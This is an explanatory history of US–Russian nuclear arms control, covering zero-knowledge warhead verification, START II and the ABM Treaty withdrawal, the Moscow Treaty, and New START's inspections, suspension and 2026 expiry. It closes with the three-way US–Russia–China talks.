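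An information barrier collects secret data and is designed to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting the data, first in 2012 and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). To show that two warheads are the same, they adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

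The host fires neutrons through a warhead at a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, or preload, before the inspection. If a genuine warhead would add 400 counts at one detector, the host preloads that detector with 600. Where a genuine warhead would add only 150, the host preloads 850. Every detector then ends at 1,000, which is also what it would show with no preload and no object in the way. The inspector sees a blank image that he or she could have predicted.

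A fake that adds 500 counts at the first position would bring the total to 1,100. The host could hide this by dishonestly preloading 500 counts. The inspector therefore brings in a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine and randomly chooses which preloaded detector to use on each object.

| Object | Preload | Object adds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
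| Fake | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Fake with a dishonest preload | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead with the dishonest preload | 500 | 400 | 900 |

If the host supplies one sound detector and one rigged one, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspector will pair them as the host hoped. Otherwise the totals are 900 and 1,100, which expose the fraud and reveal something about the warhead's design. The chance of cheating undetected through five rounds is one in 32, in line with the 95 percent confidence that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give for five rounds.

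Real counts vary randomly. When the expected total is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so about 95 percent of genuine totals fall between 937 and 1,063. A total of 1,100 would stand out, but a better fake that added 420 counts would give about 1,020 and could easily pass. The inspector can catch it by repeating the measurement, because over 25 rounds the excess grows to 500 counts, while the standard deviation of the combined total grows only to about 158.

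The preload has to vary randomly too. If it were exactly 600 every time, only the 400 counts from the warhead would vary, and the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 32. An inspector could then work out the secret number from the spread of repeated readings.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turned into lasting bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes had no electronics for either side to tamper with, and the host could preload them by exposing them to neutrons beforehand. The team compared five arrangements with a reference at seven detector positions, with an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles at each position.

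| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | consistent with random variation |
| Left and right sides swapped | clearly different |
| One steel cube added | clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | different, but less clearly |

A genuine object would produce a deviation as large as the last one about 1.3 percent of the time, so whether the fake fails depends on how many false alarms the two sides will accept. They could agree on a stricter test or repeat the measurement.

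Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, with nine suspect warheads and one genuine reference. Suppose all nine are fakes and the host prepares nine dishonest preloads and one honest one. The honest preload has a one in ten chance of going to the reference, which would hide the fraud. If it goes elsewhere, they assume a 10 percent chance that random variation still hides the mismatch. The host's total chance of escaping detection in a single round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. That might be low enough to deter cheating, and more rounds would lower it further.

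The experiment showed that the method could work, but it used no nuclear material and examined the objects from only one angle at one neutron energy. Inspectors would also need a reference warhead they trusted, because the zero-knowledge method can prove only that a suspect warhead matches the reference, and fake warheads could pass if the reference were also fake.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

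*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software prototype for tracking declared warheads. Each country would commit to coded records of its warheads that it could not secretly change later. It could then prove that the records obeyed a treaty's rules without disclosing sensitive details such as how it operates its forces. The researchers tested the system in simulations. It could expose inconsistent declarations, but someone would still have to check that each record matched a real warhead, and a country could leave a warhead out.

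Undeclared warheads matter more as arsenals shrink, an argument that Cliff and colleagues trace to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, in 1961. Forty hidden warheads would add 1 percent to one side's force if two rivals kept 4,000 each, but 40 percent if they kept 100 each. The Trilateral Initiative's working group informally treated a loss of about 1 percent of the monitored material as the point where cheating could become strategically important. To meet a similar standard for an arsenal of 100 warheads, inspectors would have to find a single hidden one.

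Radiation detectors cannot find hidden warheads, because their range is too short and shielding can block the radiation. British government researchers studied indirect signs of activity at weapons plants, including power use, staff movements and traces of material released into the air. They concluded that monitoring these signs would work better alongside inspections, including challenge inspections, which one side demands when it suspects cheating. A right to search anywhere would raise the same problem as in 1987, when the United States decided it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right. Inspectors who had it would still need to know where to look.

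Old records could help, but only if they were complete and had not been falsified. Cochran argues that the earlier two countries start verifying reductions together, the more confidence each can have in the other's later declarations. The United States and Russia missed a large opportunity in the 1990s, when they dismantled thousands of warheads without letting each other verify the work. Inspectors can no longer examine those warheads to check the records.

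## START II, missile defence and the Moscow Treaty

The second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II) would have cut the United States and Russia to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads each and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. President George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed it on 3 January 1993, and both countries' legislatures approved it, but it never entered into force. Russia had made START II conditional on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty of 1972, and abandoned it the day after the United States left in June 2002. By then the two governments had signed a looser agreement, the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own and let each side decide how to count its warheads.

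In January 1992 Bush proposed a limit of about 4,700 warheads if both sides gave up MIRVed ICBMs. A day later Yeltsin suggested 2,000 to 2,500 and reportedly wanted MIRVs off submarine missiles as well, according to NTI's *START II*. They settled on a number in between and allowed MIRVs at sea, where the United States had most of its warheads. The treaty capped submarine warheads at 1,750, set a deadline of 1 January 2003 and ended START I's discount for bombers, according to the text in NTI's *START II Treaty*.

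Russia would have had to destroy all its SS-18s. The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) explains that Russia could have reused 90 of the silos for smaller missiles if crews had first poured five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitted a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18.

### Why MIRVs in silos invite attack

An attacker needs only one or two warheads to destroy a silo, however many warheads the missile inside carries. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads in silos, and one attacks with two warheads per silo. If each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the pair has a 96 percent chance. The number of warheads destroyed for each one used is:

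m × 0.96 ÷ 2

Here m is the number of warheads on each missile. The table compares ten-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Silos on each side | 100 | 1,000 |
| Silos attacked | 100 | 500 |
| Warheads the attacker uses | 200 | 1,000 |
| Warheads the attack destroys | 960 | 480 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 800 | 0 |
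| Defender's remaining warheads | 40 | 520 |

If each missile carries ten warheads, the side that strikes first ends up with 20 times as many warheads as its rival. But if each carries only one, the attacker disarms itself while the rival keeps more than half its force. An attack destroys more warheads than it uses once missiles carry more than about two each, so even the Minuteman III, which carried three, was a worthwhile target.

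The example leaves out submarines and bombers. The United States had 5,760 warheads on submarine missiles in 1990, and an attack on its silos would not have hit the submarines at sea, so a Soviet first strike would still have brought devastating retaliation. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2008) describes the more realistic danger, which was that one side would launch its missiles early in a crisis. START I's limit on SS-18s was also meant to discourage this. In such a crisis, a false warning could have started a war that neither side wanted.

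### Why the ban fell harder on Russia

Air & Space Forces Magazine published these estimates in 1996 of the forces each side would have under START II.

| Warheads on | US, 1990 | US, 2003 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,450 | 500 | 6,612 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 5,760 | 1,680 | 2,804 | 1,744 |
| Bombers | 2,353 | 1,320 | 855 | 710 |
| Total | 10,563 | 3,500 | 10,271 | 3,254 |

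Each side's total would have fallen by about 7,000, but the United States could make much of its cut by removing warheads from missiles and keeping the missiles. The treaty generally allowed a country to remove up to four warheads from a missile. This was enough to reduce a three-warhead Minuteman III to the one warhead permitted, but not a ten-warhead Russian SS-18. Russia won an exception to the four-warhead limit for 105 of its six-warhead SS-19s, but had to scrap or replace its other multiple-warhead ICBMs.

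The United States could also have reversed its cuts faster than Russia. It planned to remove two warheads from each of 500 Minuteman IIIs and three from each of 336 Trident submarine missiles, or 2,008 in total. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) cites two Russian critics who put the number at 2,000. Russia could have put 525 warheads back on its SS-19s. START II also dropped START I's requirement to replace the platform that held the removed warheads, which made it easier to put them back.

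Russia would have had to build new missiles to reach 3,500 warheads without MIRVed ICBMs. Lev Rokhlin, chairman of the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, said it would need 500 to 700, which would cost $40 billion to $50 billion including silos and other infrastructure. That was more than twice what Russia could expect from the entire uranium sale. Rokhlin opposed the treaty and may have exaggerated. The American estimate of 800 Russian ICBMs does imply about 700 single-warhead missiles besides the SS-19s, but Russia already had some of those.

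Many Russian supporters of START II agreed that it favoured the United States. But they argued that Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles, so its arsenal would shrink anyway, perhaps to 1,500 warheads by 2010. Without a treaty, the United States could keep more than 8,000. Opponents wanted to extend the life of the SS-18s and put three warheads on each of Russia's newest ICBMs. This would have been cheaper than building hundreds of single-warhead missiles.

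### The START III outline

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997 to try to address these objections. They agreed to move the START II deadline to the end of 2007, by which time many of the Russian missiles would have reached the end of their service lives. Both sides would still deactivate the weapons by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads. They also outlined a third treaty, START III, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, which would have spared Russia from building hundreds of missiles to match the United States.

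START III would also have addressed the destruction of warheads, which no earlier treaty had required. The outline called for openness about warhead stocks and separate discussions of tactical weapons and sea-launched cruise missiles. Destroying warheads would have reduced the American advantage in stored warheads, but negotiators would have had to solve the verification problems that the Trilateral Initiative was then working on.

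The order of the negotiations was a weakness of the plan. The United States would not open formal talks on START III until START II was in force, so the Duma had to accept a treaty it disliked and trust that a better one would follow. Opponents pointed out that the United States might lose interest once it had the MIRV ban. The two governments held consultations and exchanged draft texts in 2000 but never began formal negotiations.

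### Ratification in two legislatures

The United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4 on 26 January 1996. The Duma needed only a simple majority, but it did not approve the treaty until more than four years later.

Yeltsin submitted the treaty in 1995, when it had too little support for a vote. Deputies objected to its terms and to NATO's plan to admit countries in Central and Eastern Europe. Some argued that tactical nuclear weapons based in the new member states could hit targets in Russia that otherwise only strategic weapons could reach. Russia's conventional forces were also decaying, which made its nuclear weapons seem more important. Many deputies wanted a plan to pay for the remaining nuclear forces before they voted.

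Other delays had little to do with the treaty. In spring 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by ignoring his other priorities. The Duma put off the treaty again in December, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. It then scheduled a debate for 2 April 1999 but cancelled it after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

The Communists, who led the opposition, lost seats in the December 1999 election, and Yeltsin resigned at the end of that month. His successor, Putin, pressed the Duma to approve START II, and it did so on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. By then NATO had expanded and the dispute over missile defence had worsened. The change in Russian politics therefore explains the timing better than any improvement in the treaty or in relations with Washington.

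START II could take effect only when the two governments exchanged ratification documents, so some reference pages are wrong to give the date of Russia's ratification as the date it took effect. Russia's ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, forbade the exchange until the United States had ratified the new deadline and several 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. One of these agreements confirmed that Russia and three other former Soviet republics had taken the Soviet Union's place in the ABM Treaty, and others clarified which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. The law also allowed Russia to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

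The Senate had approved the original treaty but not these additions. According to *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000), Clinton's administration held them back largely because Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, had indicated that the ABM agreements would fail. Helms thought the ABM Treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union and did not want to revive it. The two legislatures had therefore approved START II on different terms.

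### How limits on missile defence support cuts

A government that fears its rival's defences has reason to build more missiles, so that enough will survive a surprise attack and get past those defences. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) argues that without limits on defences, the two Cold War arsenals would have been even larger. After a 1974 amendment, the ABM Treaty allowed each side only 100 interceptors at a single site.

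Defences matter more as arsenals shrink. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads, and the attacker has 100 interceptors that each have a 50 percent chance of stopping a surviving warhead. The interceptors would stop about 5 percent of the surviving warheads if the country had started with 10,000, but about half if it had started with 1,000.

| Warheads before the attack | Survivors | Warheads that get through |
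|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 550 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 100 |
| 300 | 30 | about 3 |

The first row is the START I limit, and the second is roughly what many Russians expected to have by 2010. Yuriy Maslyukov, a Communist former deputy, warned in 1998 that the number could be as low as 300. The success rates are invented, but they show why Russia would not accept deep cuts without limits on defences. START II increased this concern because it banned MIRVed ICBMs, which were a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors.

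### The US withdrawal

Clinton wanted to change the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a limited defence in Alaska, but Russia objected. President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In his statement and the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the administration argued that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended with the Soviet Union. It said the main danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states developing long-range missiles, and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against them.

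The argument about hostile states was stronger than the one about terrorists, since the attackers of September 2001 had not used missiles. A small system might stop a few missiles from a minor power but could not stop thousands from Russia. Many Russian deputies accepted that a small system was no threat, but they expected the United States to expand it later, and Bush offered no binding limit. Putin, however, said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, and the White House welcomed this judgement in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

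The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In April 2000 Putin had threatened to leave the whole system of arms control treaties if the United States withdrew, but Russia gave up only START II. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) calls Russia's announcement more symbolic than substantive. START II was already stuck in the Senate, so the American withdrawal ended its remaining chances but was not the only cause of its failure.

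Russia could now keep its SS-18s and build new MIRVed ICBMs. Bush's father had called MIRVs the most destabilising strategic weapons, but a State Department spokesman said Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Russia today has a newer MIRVed ICBM, the RS-24 Yars (pictured in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?*, 2026).

### The Moscow Treaty

In November 2001 Bush announced that the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, whether or not Russia did the same. He thought a handshake would be enough, but Putin wanted a binding treaty with a limit of 1,500, counting rules like those of START I, and the destruction of the missiles and warheads withdrawn from service.

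According to Woolf, Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured one because it would help Putin against his domestic critics. In March 2002 Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, from opposing parties, insisted that the Senate vote on any agreement as a treaty. Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May. The agreement took the legal form Russia wanted, but nearly all its terms were those the United States had sought.

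| | START II | START III outline | Moscow Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads per side | 3,000–3,500 | 2,000–2,500 | 1,700–2,200 |
| Deadline | 2003, then 2007 | 2007 | 31 December 2012 |
| MIRVs on land-based missiles | banned | START II ban to continue | allowed |
| Destruction of launchers | required for some types | planned | not required |
| Destruction of warheads | not required | to be negotiated | not required |
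| Inspections | START I's, with additions | to be negotiated | none of its own |

The Moscow Treaty did not define a strategic warhead. The United States excluded warheads in storage and those assigned to submarines under repair from its count. Woolf calculates that the US total would have been nearly 4,000 if it had included all the warheads its forces could carry, so some of the apparent reduction came from the change in counting.

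The limit was to apply only on 31 December 2012, the day the Moscow Treaty was due to expire. Until then, either side could have as many warheads as START I allowed. Either could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. The limit never came into effect, because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011.

The two governments relied on START I inspections to verify the Moscow Treaty, although START I was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Those inspections were also poorly suited to the new warhead limit. The US Navy covered the warheads on its Trident missiles with a shield that had eight spaces, so inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no more than eight warheads, but not that it carried only four. American intelligence agencies reportedly thought that Russia could exceed the limit by a few hundred warheads without detection. The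 Bush administration accepted this risk partly because it no longer regarded Russia as an enemy.

### What the treaty added

The Moscow Treaty probably added little to the cuts, because Bush had chosen the American numbers before the talks began and Russia could not afford to keep a larger force. Pavel Podvig, a Russian analyst quoted on the Russian arms control website STAR Site, wrote in February 2002 that the Americans saw the agreement mainly as a way for Putin to save face after the ABM withdrawal. The treaty required the United States to give up almost nothing it wanted to keep, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0.

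Supporters of the Moscow Treaty valued it as a promise that would outlast both presidents' time in office. The treaty gave Russia some assurance about the size of the deployed American force in 2012, but none about the warheads in storage. The large cut in the American stockpile between 2003 and 2007 went beyond what the treaty required, because the United States could have met the limit by moving deployed warheads into storage.

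## New START and the end of treaty limits

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It brought back the inspections that had lapsed with START I and let inspectors check how many warheads a particular missile carried. After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, it was the only treaty still limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

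### The limits and what each side gained

Each side had until 5 February 2018 to meet three limits. The table compares these limits with the first declarations, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| | Limit for each side | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
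| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The ceiling of 800 guarded against breakout. A country could store as many spare missiles as it liked, but with few spare launchers it could not quickly add many of them to its force. As under START I, a warhead no longer counted toward the treaty's limits once crews took it off its launcher.

Russia was already below two of the three ceilings, so the United States had to make most of the cuts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*, the combined number of deployed warheads fell 16 percent, from 3,337 in 2011 to 2,794 in 2018. The limit of 1,550 was 74 percent below START I's 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association, but that comparison overstates how drastic the treaty was, because the two treaties counted warheads differently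 and both sides were already far below 6,000 by New START's count when New START took effect.

The United States mainly wanted information. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told Dumbacher (2026) for *Nukes Without Limits* that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen into a range of possibilities, which leads cautious commanders to ask for more weapons.

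Russia got a ceiling on an American force that was larger than its own in every category. The treaty also dropped START I's special restrictions on mobile missiles, which by then affected only Russian forces. Russia did not get limits on missile defence, but the preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are linked, and Russia declared at the signing that it might withdraw if American defences came to threaten its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) notes that this declaration imposed no obligation on the United States. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed.

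### Counting the real warheads

Under New START, each side declared how many warheads were actually on each missile, instead of using START I's fixed number for each type of missile. A Trident missile that had room for eight warheads but carried four counted as four. The country being inspected could still cover the warheads to protect their design, but the covers had to let inspectors count them, which the US Navy's old shield with eight spaces would not have done.

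New START also required a serial number, or unique identifier, for every ICBM, submarine missile and heavy bomber, while START I had required one only for mobile ICBMs. The two governments recorded the location of each missile and bomber in a shared database and updated it when a missile moved, so inspectors could check individual missiles as well as totals.

New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, but the Congressional Research Service considers the two quotas essentially equivalent. Ten of the 18 were for bases with deployed weapons. Each of these combined a check of the base's declared weapons with a warhead count on one missile, tasks that required two separate inspections under START I. The other eight were for storage depots, test ranges and other places with only non-deployed equipment.

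Under New START, American inspectors no longer monitored the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk. President George W. Bush's administration had agreed to end this monitoring, and Russia rebuffed American efforts to restore it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. Losing the inspectors mattered less than it would have in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built dozens of missiles a year. Russia was now adding fewer than ten a year, and the United States had spent 15 years counting its missiles under START I.

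### How a warhead inspection worked

An inspection of a missile base went as follows:

1. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at one of two agreed points of entry. Within four hours, its leader named the base.
2. The host had one hour to freeze activity there. Missiles could not leave, silo doors had to stay shut and crews had to stop work on warheads.
3. The host brought the team to the base within 24 hours and gave it a written statement of how many warheads were on each deployed missile.
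4. The team leader then chose one missile.
5. Crews uncovered the missile's front section and put a separate cover over each re-entry vehicle. The inspectors, who had examined the covers beforehand, counted the covered objects and compared the total with the host's figure.
6. The inspectors also read the serial numbers of spare missiles at the base and could look inside one launcher that the host had declared empty.

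The host had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. By then, movement at the base was frozen, so crews could not remove an extra warhead.

Suppose a country has 400 missiles and hides 100 extra warheads on them. If it puts one on each of 100 missiles, a random inspection has a 25 percent chance of finding a false warhead count, and ten inspections have a 94 percent chance. The country would do better to put four on each of 25 missiles. Ten inspections would then have only a 48 percent chance of exposing it, but over five years the chance would rise to 96 percent. The real chances of detection were somewhat lower, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases and inspectors could not reach submarines at sea.

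By the spring of 2020, the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications of movements and other activities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Four of those inspections took place in early 2020. The other 324 were the most the treaty allowed from 2011 to 2019, at 18 a year for each side, so both used their full quotas in those years. There were no inspections after early 2020, but the two sides kept exchanging notifications until 2023.

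### From the pandemic to the suspension

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. Donald Trump's first administration was then seeking a broader treaty that would include China, but China declined to take part. Late that year Trump offered Russia a short extension of New START in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Joe Biden became president sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. He and Putin extended it by five years, the longest extension it allowed. Biden did not need the Senate's approval because the treaty provided for the extension.

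The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection team, using a clause that let a country temporarily exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The United States called this a misuse of the clause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The United States also accused Russia of failing to reschedule a cancelled meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

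On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. Putin said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. This is close to the transparency–security trade-off, since what inspectors learn is more dangerous when their government is arming one's enemy. But Putin was also using the treaty as leverage. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he set conditions that had little to do with inspections, namely that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

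Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures:

- From 30 March it withheld the data that the two sides exchanged every six months.
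- From 1 June it withheld notifications about its missiles and launchers.
- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.
- It stopped providing telemetry from missile tests.

The United States also stayed within the limits. It kept notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises, as separate agreements from the 1980s required. In May it published its own totals.

The American measures were tit-for-tat. The State Department said they were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not achieve this. Russia had not announced a visit by its inspectors since February 2020, so it lost little when the United States cancelled their visas.

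### Did Russia exceed the limit?

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) finds with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. But it says Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number" at times.

Some of the uncertainty came from routine movements. When a submarine goes into long-term maintenance and crews unload its missiles, its warheads stop counting as deployed until the missiles are back on board. A country near the limit could therefore exceed it for a few weeks, perhaps unintentionally. The United States would have learned of such changes from notifications.

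American agencies reached their finding using only satellites and other national technical means. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judges that such monitoring can probably verify the limits of 700 and 800, but that the warhead limit is harder to check. The State Department acknowledges that even data exchanges and inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

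A small excess would have made almost no military difference between two countries with more than 1,500 deployed warheads each. The State Department did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American security, but the non-compliance gave opponents of arms control another reason to distrust Russia. Some Republican members of Congress had already called the 2021 extension "naive".

### The unanswered offer

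On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include a return to inspections or data exchanges. Fakti.bg (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Putin also asked the United States not to upset the existing balance, in particular by building up its missile defences.

Trump, by then president again, told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it. In early February 2026, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. The treaty expired on 5 February, and Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

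Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep them, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

### What the United States, Russia and China want

American officials complained that New START covered too few weapons and too few countries. It left out Russia's tactical weapons, where Russia has a large lead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that the treaty also left out new strategic weapons such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, although it did cover Russia's new heavy ICBM. The complaint about tactical weapons is stronger, because the cruise missile is probably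 several years from deployment and the Federation of American Scientists judged in 2020 that the new strategic weapons outside the treaty were too few to upset the strategic balance.

The other American objection was that China had no limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that its stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew from about 600 to 620 during 2025. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, almost five times as many as they estimate it added in 2025. But it has been building launchers much faster than warheads. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States.

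For American planners, each new Chinese silo is another possible target, and negotiators set New START's limits in 2010 on the assumption that the United States had only one rival of comparable size. Russia makes a similar argument about America's allies. It wants any new agreement to take account of Britain and France, which together have about 515 warheads, somewhat fewer than China.

Russia also refuses to discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of its relations with the United States. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained in 2023 that Washington chose the issues that interested it and ignored those that mattered to Moscow. During the Cold War the two countries had mostly kept arms control apart from their other disputes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, although the Senate's failure to approve SALT II was one exception.

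China has refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said in February 2026 that Russia and the United States had to cut first because China's forces were not on the same scale as theirs. China's warhead stockpile is about a sixth the size of the United States' and a seventh the size of Russia's. A freeze would make this inferiority permanent. An equal ceiling near the American level would let China expand its stockpile several times over, which the United States wants to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear what the United States would give up in return for Chinese limits, and suggests the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

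New START's counting rules would not work well for China either. Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 of China's 620 warheads are deployed, so a limit on deployed warheads would miss nearly the whole arsenal. A useful agreement would have to cover stored warheads, which no treaty has verified.

### The talks of 2026

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February 2026 to discuss a multilateral treaty, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials there the next day. The United States also held talks with Britain and France. None of this led to treaty negotiations.

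On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. In a joint statement they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set no limits and outlined no steps toward any.

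There were small signs that China might be willing to bargain. In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". But an omission from a speech is weak evidence of a new policy, and China has broken off nuclear talks with the United States before, because of arms sales to Taiwan.

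In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, called the promised dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient." The three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has existed since 2010 without producing tangible results on arms control. Kimball proposes that all five freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

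### How quickly the deployed forces could grow

Both countries took warheads off their missiles to meet the treaty limits and could put many of them back. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add.

| | United States | Russia | Time needed by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds | days or weeks for weapons already at bomber bases |
| Submarine missiles | 800–900 at full load, more realistically 400–500 | 200–300 | many months |
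| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 | several years to refill 50 empty silos |

Loading the bombers would be quickest, but live weapons on aircraft are more exposed to accidents and theft. The submarines would have to return to port one after another. Planners would probably not load every missile fully, because a crew would then have to fire eight warheads even if it needed only one or two.

If both sides loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed forces would nearly double, though their military stockpiles would not grow. Dumbacher cites an estimate that the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads within a decade, almost its entire reserve.

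Former American officials disagree about whether the United States should add warheads. Austin Long, who worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, favours a modest increase to cover the growing number of targets in China. Vaynman, who has also worked at the State Department, objects that Russia and China would respond with increases of their own and leave the United States with the problem it started with. Elliott worries that adding warheads would compete with work to replace ageing missiles, submarines and bombers, most of which is already late and over budget. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads, Arms Control Today reports.

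As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that either country had begun. The United States had taken a preparatory step in July 2025, when Congress provided $62 million to reopen the four launch tubes that the navy had disabled on each missile submarine to comply with New START. The work could start in March 2026. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it.

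A small increase would be hard for outsiders to detect. Kristensen and Korda note that the public no longer gets the official figures that the treaty used to provide. Governments still have satellites, but American agencies that relied on them were already unsure whether Russia was over the limit in 2024.

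## How much of the decline the treaties caused

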